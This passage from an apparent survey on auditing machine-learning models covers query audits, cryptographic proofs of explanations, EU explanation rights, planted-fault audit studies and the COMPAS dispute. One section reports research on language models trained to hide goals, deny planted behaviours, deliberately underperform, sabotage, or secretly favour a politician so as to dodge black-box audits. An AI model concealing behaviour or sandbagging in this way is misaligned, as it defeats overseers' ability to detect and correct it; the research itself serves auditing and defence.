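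For decision trees, the provider returns the questions that led to each decision. If the feature of interest is not among them, the auditor changes the answer to one of the questions and follows another branch. Yadav and colleagues ran this search 1,000 times on each of several trees. The table shows the average number of queries for trees up to 15 questions deep.

| Data set | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
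|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit card default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The auditor stops as soon as the feature appears in a path. But a tree can split on sex and still give the same decision on both branches, so a careful auditor would confirm the result with two queries that differ only in sex.

Much of this benefit disappears if the auditor has to check the explanations. Estimating an anchor's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 queries, whereas testing 59 random pairs takes 118 queries and gives a 95% chance of finding a feature that matters for 5% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie, which agrees with Bordt and colleagues' advice. A counterfactual is easier to check in one respect, because a single query confirms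 that its label differs, but confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be very hard.

Checking labels and explanations against each other also fails if the provider answers every query from a substitute model, because the auditor cannot detect the substitution from the answers alone. As one remedy, Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party who answers the queries.

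### Proofs of correct computation

Cryptography can tie the explanation to the model without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two standard tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The commitment is a short string, published by the lender, that fixes the model's weights but keeps them hidden. If the lender later uses other weights, they will not match the string. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on hidden data was correct and reveals nothing else about the data.

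The procedure for one applicant has four steps:

1. The lender commits to the weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes the settings of the explanation method or commits to them.
2. The applicant submits an application and a random number of their own.
3. The lender combines the two random numbers to generate the variants for LIME, so neither side controls which variants come up. It queries the model on them and fits the surrogate.
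4. The lender returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

Such proofs are slow to produce, so the researchers kept their tests small. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and forests of five or six trees. Most tests used 300 variants per explanation, compared with LIME's usual 5,000. For the networks, producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A version that first searches for the decision boundary, so that the variants include both labels, took almost five minutes. Large commercial models would need much more computation.

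A valid proof shows that the lender used the committed model for both the prediction and the explanation, and that it ran the agreed method correctly. This addresses the model-swapping that an auditor cannot detect from answers alone. The proof does not show that the surrogate matches the model well, that the chosen settings were sensible, that the explanation is informative, or that the lender entered the applicant's details correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could commit to a model built to produce innocuous explanations, and that preventing this would require proof of how the provider trained the model.

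Later work addresses that requirement for one common type of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a proof that a committed boosted-tree model is the one that the training program XGBoost produces from a committed data set. The lender cannot alter the model after training. But the data stay hidden, and the proof does not show that they are accurate or fair. If loan officers refused everyone from one district for years, a model correctly trained on their decisions will probably do the same.

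*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) covers a different kind of explanation, an estimate of how a prediction would change if the model had been trained on other data. A powerful but untrusted party computes the estimates, and a checker with fewer resources tests them by retraining the model a limited number of times. The number of retrainings depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the data set. A regulator with the training data could run this check, but an applicant could not.

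### What EU law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. The main judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union delivered on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

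The next dispute was about what the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by a Vienna court asked for the customer's data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let the customer verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court believed that nothing less would make the information verifiable.

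The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far changes in her data would have altered the result, as a counterfactual does. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

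A surrogate fitted only to outputs is weak evidence of which procedure was applied, because different procedures can give the same outputs. The ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this by letting someone other than the company and the customer see the disputed information, although a court may need an expert to test it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, when a decision that relies on them has legal or similarly significant effects. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the decision with a system's help.

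It is now less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, now in force, has moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. An applicant can safely rely on Article 86 only from the later date, because it covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III. Someone could argue that it already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations.

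### Grounds for overturning a decision

An applicant who has a correct explanation may still lack grounds to have the decision reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision, which means arguing that the lender got it wrong, from seeking recourse, which means accepting the decision and asking what to change.

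People can check an explanation by comparing it with common sense, assuming that the common sense is right. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would approve the same application at 40,100. If such similar applicants deserve the same decision, the lender's model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

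LIME weights give an applicant even weaker grounds for challenging a decision. Suppose a weight indicates that a higher income lowers the estimated chance of repayment, when it should raise that chance. If the surrogate fits well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere near the applicant, but correcting it might not change any decision. Anchors can reveal a wrong decision near the applicant, though not necessarily the applicant's own. Most models make some mistakes near any given person, so a lender has little reason to reverse its decision.

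Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards:

- **Conflicting models.** Suppose the lender could equally well have trained 100 other models, and 70 of them refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Whichever decision is right, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 30% chance of getting it wrong.
- **Wrong data.** Suppose an applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 20, but the lender recorded a debt of 30. The recorded difference of 15 leads to a refusal, and the true difference of 25 would lead to approval outside the refused district. A query with the correct debt shows this.
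- **Evidence the model did not consider.** The applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the form did not ask about.

An applicant would struggle to show that conflicting models exist, because finding them requires the lender's data and training procedure. Errors in the applicant's data are easier to show, since the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The applicant then needs only a few queries, which Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders allow.

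*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) makes a similar recommendation. It argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of their own. Even a few such tests could expose our lender's rule, because an applicant who passed the income test could change only the district and see the model approve the application.

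That result would also be grounds for a kind of complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. They ask whether a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards, and a lender that purposely refuses applicants from a district may consider the refusal correct. But if the law forbids the lender to use the address, the applicant does not have to show that they would have repaid the loan. Two applications that differ only in address but receive different decisions are direct evidence that the lender used it.

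## Tests with planted faults

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a lender's model can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something, because nobody has a list of the model's real faults to check the audit against. Researchers therefore test audits by putting a known fault into a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they did.

### What a planted fault can test

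In the basic design, researchers copy a working model, alter some of the copies and mix them with unaltered ones. An auditor examines the copies, and the researchers count how many faults it misses in the altered ones and how often it reports a fault in the unaltered ones. An AI auditor can examine the same model with queries alone and then, in a fresh session, with the weights as well, so a consistent difference between the results must come from access to the weights.

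In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested explanation methods systematically by planting four faults: a background that predicted the class, wrong labels in the training data, weights reset to their starting state, and test inputs unlike the training data. Feature attributions could reveal a model's reliance on the background but could not conclusively separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones, so a method that detects one kind of fault may miss another.

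Researchers can plant only the faults they think of. If every planted exception depends on a single field of a loan application, a script that changes one field at a time could score 100% and still miss an exception for young people who rent, which depends on two fields. The user's expectations also matter. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations often reveal a misleading signal that someone already suspects, but seem less likely to reveal an unexpected one.

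*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that a planted fault must also be strong enough for the model to pick up and natural enough to resemble a real one. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet.

### A blind audit of 32 stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted faults in classifiers trained on data from real patients. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in the 1990s and recorded 25 facts about each at entry, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Liu and Yang trained four models to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months. Each set had a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (which mostly adds up one curve per input), a set of boosted trees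 and a neural network. They made three faulty copies of each of these eight clean models, for 32 models in total.

Each fault changed the model's logit, also called the log-odds. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a 50% risk of death into 27%.

| Planted fault | Patients affected | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lowered by 1 for a subgroup, such as women with a certain loss of vision | 6% to 13% | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
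| Effect of a known risk factor reversed | 1% to 96% | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Log-odds raised or lowered by 1 above some age, blood pressure or delay | 24% to 66% | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, which examined each model three times in separate sessions. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model and received their log-odds, but could not see the weights. Its instructions were to write a formula that reproduced the model, and to list the model's problems and the relationships that doctors would not expect. The instructions did not mention planted faults. A typical run took 16 minutes, during which the auditor executed 12 pieces of code. A program then checked the reply against rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

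GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there are effectively 24 independent cases, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial vision. That effect averaged only 0.29 in the clean model, while the other reversed effects ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

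Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 faults through queries. They knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, so it was not a fair comparison with GPT-6 Astra. But the script's success shows that queries were enough to find every fault, including the one GPT-6 Astra missed.

### Reading a formula with 128 terms

The global surrogate formulas that GPT-6 Astra wrote matched the models closely. Their mean R² on the records of later patients was 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that used a standard analyst's recipe. GPT-6 Astra's median formula had 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better at equal length.

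About 25 of the 128 terms multiplied two inputs together, so each of the 25 inputs appeared in about two such products on average. A doctor who wants to know how much drowsiness raises the predicted risk would typically have to look up two other facts about the patient.

The other 100 or so terms are easier to read than their number suggests. Twenty-one of the inputs are yes/no questions, which need only one term each. A reader could view the remaining 80 or so terms as four graphs, for age, blood pressure, hours since the stroke and the number of symptoms that doctors could not assess. Even so, Liu and Yang regard such a surrogate as a description to test, not one that a clinician can understand at a glance.

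A high overall score can hide errors about a small group, as with the lender's refused district. The analyst's formula had an R² of at least 0.90 for every model, yet it had no term for the combination of conditions that defined any of the eight planted subgroups, which held up to 13% of patients.

### Sorting the reported problems

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. It listed an average of 10 problems per run on faulty models and 17 per run on clean models. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 60% failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported subgroup or step generally had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average.

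After seeing this result, Liu and Yang sorted the 655 failed reports into three groups:

- 412 described an effect that was in the model but was too small to pass. Nearly all were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, enough to change a 50% risk to 54%.
- 79 described something the model did for at least 5% of patients, though not on average.
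- 164 described something the program could not find in the model. These made up 15% of all checkable reports.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs on faulty models, the planted fault came first in the list. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. The first problem passed the check in only six of these 21 runs, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is clean therefore can't assume that the first item is a real fault. Further queries can show whether it is, without any patient data, and Liu and Yang recommend that a program check every report before a person reads it.

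A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and an accurate description of the model includes that noise. Checking a report against the model therefore doesn't establish that the pattern holds for patients. GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models, and 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held among the later patients. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the rates were similar: 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan.

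### Bigger and sharper than real faults

Most of the planted faults were easy to encounter in a small random sample. If a fault affects 6% of patients, a random sample of 50 includes at least one affected patient about 95% of the time. One reversal affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, but it changed their log-odds by 3.85 on average. Our lender's rule also affects 1% of applicants, and a similar exception with a small effect would be much harder to notice.

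The instructions also included a definition of a problem for GPT-6 Astra to use, which covered exactly the three kinds of fault that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that the study does not show what a language model would find without this help.

Another difference is that the researchers added the faults to finished models, so each fault applied exactly when its conditions were met. Models that learn a fault from bad data tend to blur it. Liu and Yang tested such a case in an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), using simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In the training data, they lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as if some families had taken dying patients home and nobody had recorded the deaths. The reduction was 3.0 on the log-odds scale, but the network's predictions for these women fell by only 1.6.

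GPT-6 Astra found this subtler fault in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three with predictions alone. On a network trained on correct records, it raised a false alarm in one of three runs with the weights and in none of three without them. In other networks with up to 38,401 weights, it again recovered planted relationships as well from predictions alone as from the weights. When it had the weights but could not run code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to calculate mattered more than access to the weights.

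The stroke study adds little to this comparison because GPT-6 Astra had weights only for the two clean neural networks, where they raised the mean R² from 0.947 to 0.951. The study did not test whether weights would have helped it find the faults. Both studies also suited queries well, because the models had at most 25 inputs and returned exact scores, and the auditor could run as many queries as it could fit into its code.

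### Language models with hidden behaviours

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the texts that a language model accepts as input, and developers can train the model to conceal a fault. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three did (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can label. But four teams are too few to isolate the effect of one kind of access, and people cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times with and without a given tool (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025).

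Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and was then trained not to admit it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses after each investigation and was counted as successful if any was right.

With only chat access, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of texts, and the audited model continued them as raw text, outside the chat format. When the auditor had to write the texts itself, the same access brought no improvement over chat, so the choice of texts made a difference of more than 20 percentage points. The tool requires no access to the weights, but an auditor given only a chat window could not use it.

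Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity had mixed effects. They helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. Five such tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Sometimes a tool revealed relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use, so a more capable auditor might benefit more.

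AuditBench measures how often an auditor finds the fault but not how often it raises a false alarm, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine of the auditor's ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Some of the behaviours may also be too weak to count as faults. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of the benchmark, and only seven showed the behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did.

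### When queries are scarce

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ran a test closer to explaining a classifier. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car, from ten labelled fields. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten random inputs with a model's answers and had to predict that model's answers to other inputs. When asked, some models gave true reasons and some gave false ones, while others had no training in giving reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

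| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No trained reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a method related to gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Four other inside tools | 73.3–74.9 | 70.7–73.5 | 74.9–75.5 |

Honest reasons helped more than any tool for inspecting the model's internals. Without honest reasons, gradients and relevance patching added about three to five points, and the other tools added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that the less useful tools mostly detected which fields were in the input, whereas gradients reflected which fields affected the answer.

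Relevance patching had an advantage of about ten points when the auditor had only three answers to learn from, and the advantage shrank with more answers. The auditor also couldn't choose the inputs. An auditor who could change one field at a time would learn directly which fields matter, so the test probably understates what ordinary query access offers. It does show that access to the model's internals can partly make up for a shortage of queries.

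### Artificial traces of planting

How a fault is planted can determine whether inside tools, which examine a model's internal workings, succeed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models the same harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. The success of four inside tools still varied widely between methods. The tools often did worst when the researchers had blended the habit into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

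How much a tool helps also depends on the kind of fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about gender, age and race in a model that answers medical questions. All three tools they tested that look inside the model helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at finding the age bias. Auditors that could only query the model did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

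In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied oddities that models already had instead of planting new ones. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked an AI auditor to predict from the original conversation whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools that read internal activity did not improve the auditor's predictions, although all three had helped in tests with planted behaviours.

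Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they leave traces of ideas that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a naturally occurring odd behaviour is usually in the conversation, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. The result is limited because the auditor could not run the edits, which anyone with query access could do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes making them useful to auditing agents as an open problem.

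### Retraining the model and reading its data

Inside access can also mean permission to retrain a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Using queries and tools for reading internal activity, the auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly accused the three honest ones of underperforming deliberately. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the two underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deliberate underperformance. Retraining looked more useful in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models*, where a method that retrains a limited part of the model worked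 on all seven models that had passed the screening.

Queries are more reliable when a model doesn't hide its fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless models.

When a fault appears only in narrow circumstances, auditors may do better to search the training data than to query the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in rare situations. Auditors who queried the models found nothing until they knew who the politician was, but screening samples of the training data revealed the harmful examples.

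## Choosing between a surrogate, a transparent model and inside access

The auditors in those tests had to work with the models they were given. An organization that is still choosing a model can avoid much of this work by using a transparent one, such as a short rule list or a scoring table, which people can read directly.

### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations should use a transparent model whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. If a simple surrogate matched the target model on every input, the owner could discard the model and use the surrogate. Our lender could do this, because the rule "approve if income minus debt is over 20,000, unless the applicant lives in the district" matches every decision. The lender could publish the rule and decide by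 it. If no simple surrogate matches everywhere, an applicant who gets an explanation from one with 90% fidelity can't tell whether their case is in the 10% where the surrogate and the model disagree.

This objection applies to surrogates meant to cover every input, but a narrower explanation can be exactly true of a complicated model. The counterfactual "You would have been approved with 1,000 less debt" describes one other application, so a single query can confirm it. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals, because the smallest change that would alter the decision may differ from person to person and depend on facts that aren't in the database.

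Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task.

### How much accuracy a transparent model loses

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models made a bigger difference, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

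Good short models can be hard to find. To build a rule list, a computer looks for the one that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy we would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but a program called CORELS found the best one for a set of Florida arrest records in under a minute:

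1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these records, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. But according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen defendants only 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) note in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that even the most powerful machine-learning tools seem to do no better than simple rules at this task. New arrests are probably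 hard to predict from such records, so we can infer little from the similar error rates about tasks where the data are more predictive.

Predicting medical insurance costs is one such task. In Eshbaugh's experiment, the linear model's squared error was about 70% larger than the neural network's. A different kind of transparent model, such as a few rules about combinations of features, might have recovered some of the difference. The experiment also supports Rudin, because the linear surrogate fitted to the network predicted costs even less well than the linear model trained on real outcomes. An organization that wants a simple model should therefore train it on those outcomes instead of on a black box's predictions.

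Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage on images. For tables, the loss seems to vary between data sets. This is a good argument for the weaker of the two rules, because that rule would make organizations measure the loss before accepting a black box.

### What ProPublica found about COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new arrest. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. It matched the pretrial scores with later arrests and drew two conclusions about race.

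ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score came from a surrogate. ProPublica fitted a logistic formula that predicts whether a defendant's score was medium or high, using race, sex, age band, prior offences, the type of charge and whether the person was arrested again within two years. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the formula gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a black man of the same age band and record, it gives 25.9%, which is 45% higher. That figure doesn't apply to everyone, because if both men had ten prior offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative difference of 10%.

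ProPublica did not need a surrogate for its second conclusion, because it compared the scores with later arrests. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among people who were arrested again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

### The dispute over age and missing inputs

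*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that the first conclusion is invalid, partly because of how ProPublica handled age. ProPublica's formula has three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45) and ignores age differences within each band.

To estimate how COMPAS uses age, they took the lowest of the raw scores behind the 1-to-10 scale at each age. They assumed that the score adds up a separate term for each input, and that a criminal record or a worrying answer can only raise it. Under these assumptions, someone with the least risky answers has the lowest possible score for their age, so the lowest scores show the effect of age alone. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls with age in a straight line, but the lowest scores fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33 and by 0.033 a year from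 there to about 50. Northpointe replied that the formula was an informal description.

The median black defendant in the data was 27 and the median white defendant was 33. ProPublica's formula puts both ages in the same band, but on this estimate the six-year gap alone makes their raw scores differ by 6 × 0.056 = 0.34. A surrogate that can't attribute this difference to age may attribute it to race.

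The other problem is missing inputs. COMPAS draws on 12 questions about work and education and 10 about drug use, and the public records contain none of the answers. If some of these answers raise the score and are more common among black defendants, a surrogate that includes race will use race as a substitute for the missing answers. Rudin and colleagues also fitted their own surrogates, after subtracting the estimated effect of age. Their boosted trees had a typical error of 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. The researchers suggest that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history, but acknowledge that they can't verify this without the formula.

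*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures how much models that fit the recorded scores can differ in their reliance on race and sex. It considers every model in a broad class that fits the scores almost as well as a reference model does. Scrambling the defendants' race and sex makes no difference to the error of some of these models, but raises the error of others by up to 56%.

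### ProPublica's side

A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concludes that ProPublica failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased. But ProPublica had reported that race is not among the 137 questions on the COMPAS form. ProPublica's 45% figure describes how scores differed between groups with similar records, and it can be a fair summary of that difference even if the formula never uses race. The dispute resembles the one between interventional and conditional SHAP values, which is over whether to explain what the program does with a field or whether its decisions vary with a characteristic.

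The criticism about age bands also doesn't affect ProPublica's error rates, since these don't depend on how COMPAS works. Rudin and colleagues answer them separately in the 2018 preprint of their paper, where they tested a rule that predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged black defendants about ten percentage points more often than white ones, because the black defendants were younger. The gap for COMPAS is 21 points, so age alone reproduces about half of it.

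Northpointe's own objection was that ProPublica had ignored the difference in rearrest rates. ProPublica replied that it had accounted for this. In its data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. (These rates are approximate, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in ProPublica's two-year data.) Let p be a group's rearrest rate, r the share of rearrested people whom the score had flagged, and v the share of flagged people who were rearrested. The share of people wrongly flagged, among those with no new arrest, is then

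r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If r and v were the same for both groups, this share would still be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, because p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for them and 0.65 for white defendants. An imperfect score therefore can't make all three measures equal across the two groups while their rearrest rates differ.

An expert quoted by ProPublica points out that a score can look unbiased to a judge and biased to a defendant. A judge who looks only at people with medium or high scores sees similar rearrest rates, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones. But among defendants who are not rearrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones are flagged. Knowing more about the formula would not settle which comparison matters more.

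ProPublica also published its data and code, and Rudin and colleagues write that they could not have found the flaws otherwise. In their preprint, they wrongly wrote that ProPublica had treated age as linear, but they corrected this in the journal version.

### Recorded decisions and chosen queries

Neither side could submit a questionnaire to COMPAS and see the score. An analyst who has only records of decisions can study only the combinations of answers that real people gave, and only the answers that were disclosed.

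Suppose one undisclosed answer adds a point to the score, and 60% of black defendants and 40% of white defendants give it. The records would show an average gap of 0.2 points. A formula that added 0.2 points directly for being black would produce the same average gap, so the records alone would not explain it. With query access, the analyst could fill in the same questionnaire twice, change only that answer, and see the score rise by one point. Queries alone would not explain the gap either, because the questionnaire has no field for race. The analyst would use queries to measure the effect of each answer, and records to find out how the answers differ between groups.

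Records also make it hard to tell a strange rule from a typing mistake. Rudin and colleagues found people with long histories of violent charges who had the lowest violence score. Someone may have entered their data wrongly, or the formula may produce that score. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 137 answers has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. However, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues later put the number behind the violence score at 26 or fewer, which lowers the chance of a mistake to at most 23%. For the three inputs of the CORELS list, it would be 3%.

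One query can matter a great deal to the person concerned. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS form contained a mistake. He later found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score. Running COMPAS again with the correct answer would have shown whether it had.

Publishing the formula would have helped him too. Rudin thinks, judging from its documentation, that COMPAS would be readable if it were public. Northpointe has said that agencies already have full access to the scoring logic, but the people being scored do not. Researchers built surrogates of COMPAS to get around its secrecy, not because the model was too complicated to understand.

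### When a false simplification can still explain

Philosophers of science answer Rudin's claim that simplified explanations must be wrong by pointing out that scientists use false simplifications, called idealizations, all the time. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted, but it still explains why a balloon expands as it rises, because those interactions barely affect the result at low pressure. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed pollution from roads spread only five kilometres. That assumption did affect the result, because it made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

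Sullivan therefore suggests testing whether an explanation distorts only what makes no difference to the decision, and describes three possible rules:

- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the target model for every input.
- **Elimination:** if we remove any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the target model's decision stays the same.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with at least a chosen probability.

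A surrogate can pass the elimination test and still fail the map rule. The lender's income rule, for example, leaves out the district. When an applicant is refused because of a low income, the district is irrelevant, since the lender would refuse the same application from any district. The income rule explains this refusal correctly even though it is wrong about other applicants. For an approved applicant, the result depends on what "removing" the district means. If we replace it with a random applicant's district, the lender still approves the application 98% of the time. But if we try every district, one of them leads to a refusal, so the explanation fails.

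Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP mostly fall short of these standards. They fail the map rule, and in one comparison of explanation methods that Sullivan cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the model. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested elimination directly. But researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the most important feature, which suggests that neither method reliably meets the elimination standard.

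Counterfactuals can fail when people use them for the wrong purpose. Advice on how to get a loan may leave out a feature that the applicant can't change, even if it was the main reason for the refusal. That is acceptable as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason. Good advice also depends on facts about the world that a model's outputs don't contain, such as what else changes when someone takes a better-paid job.

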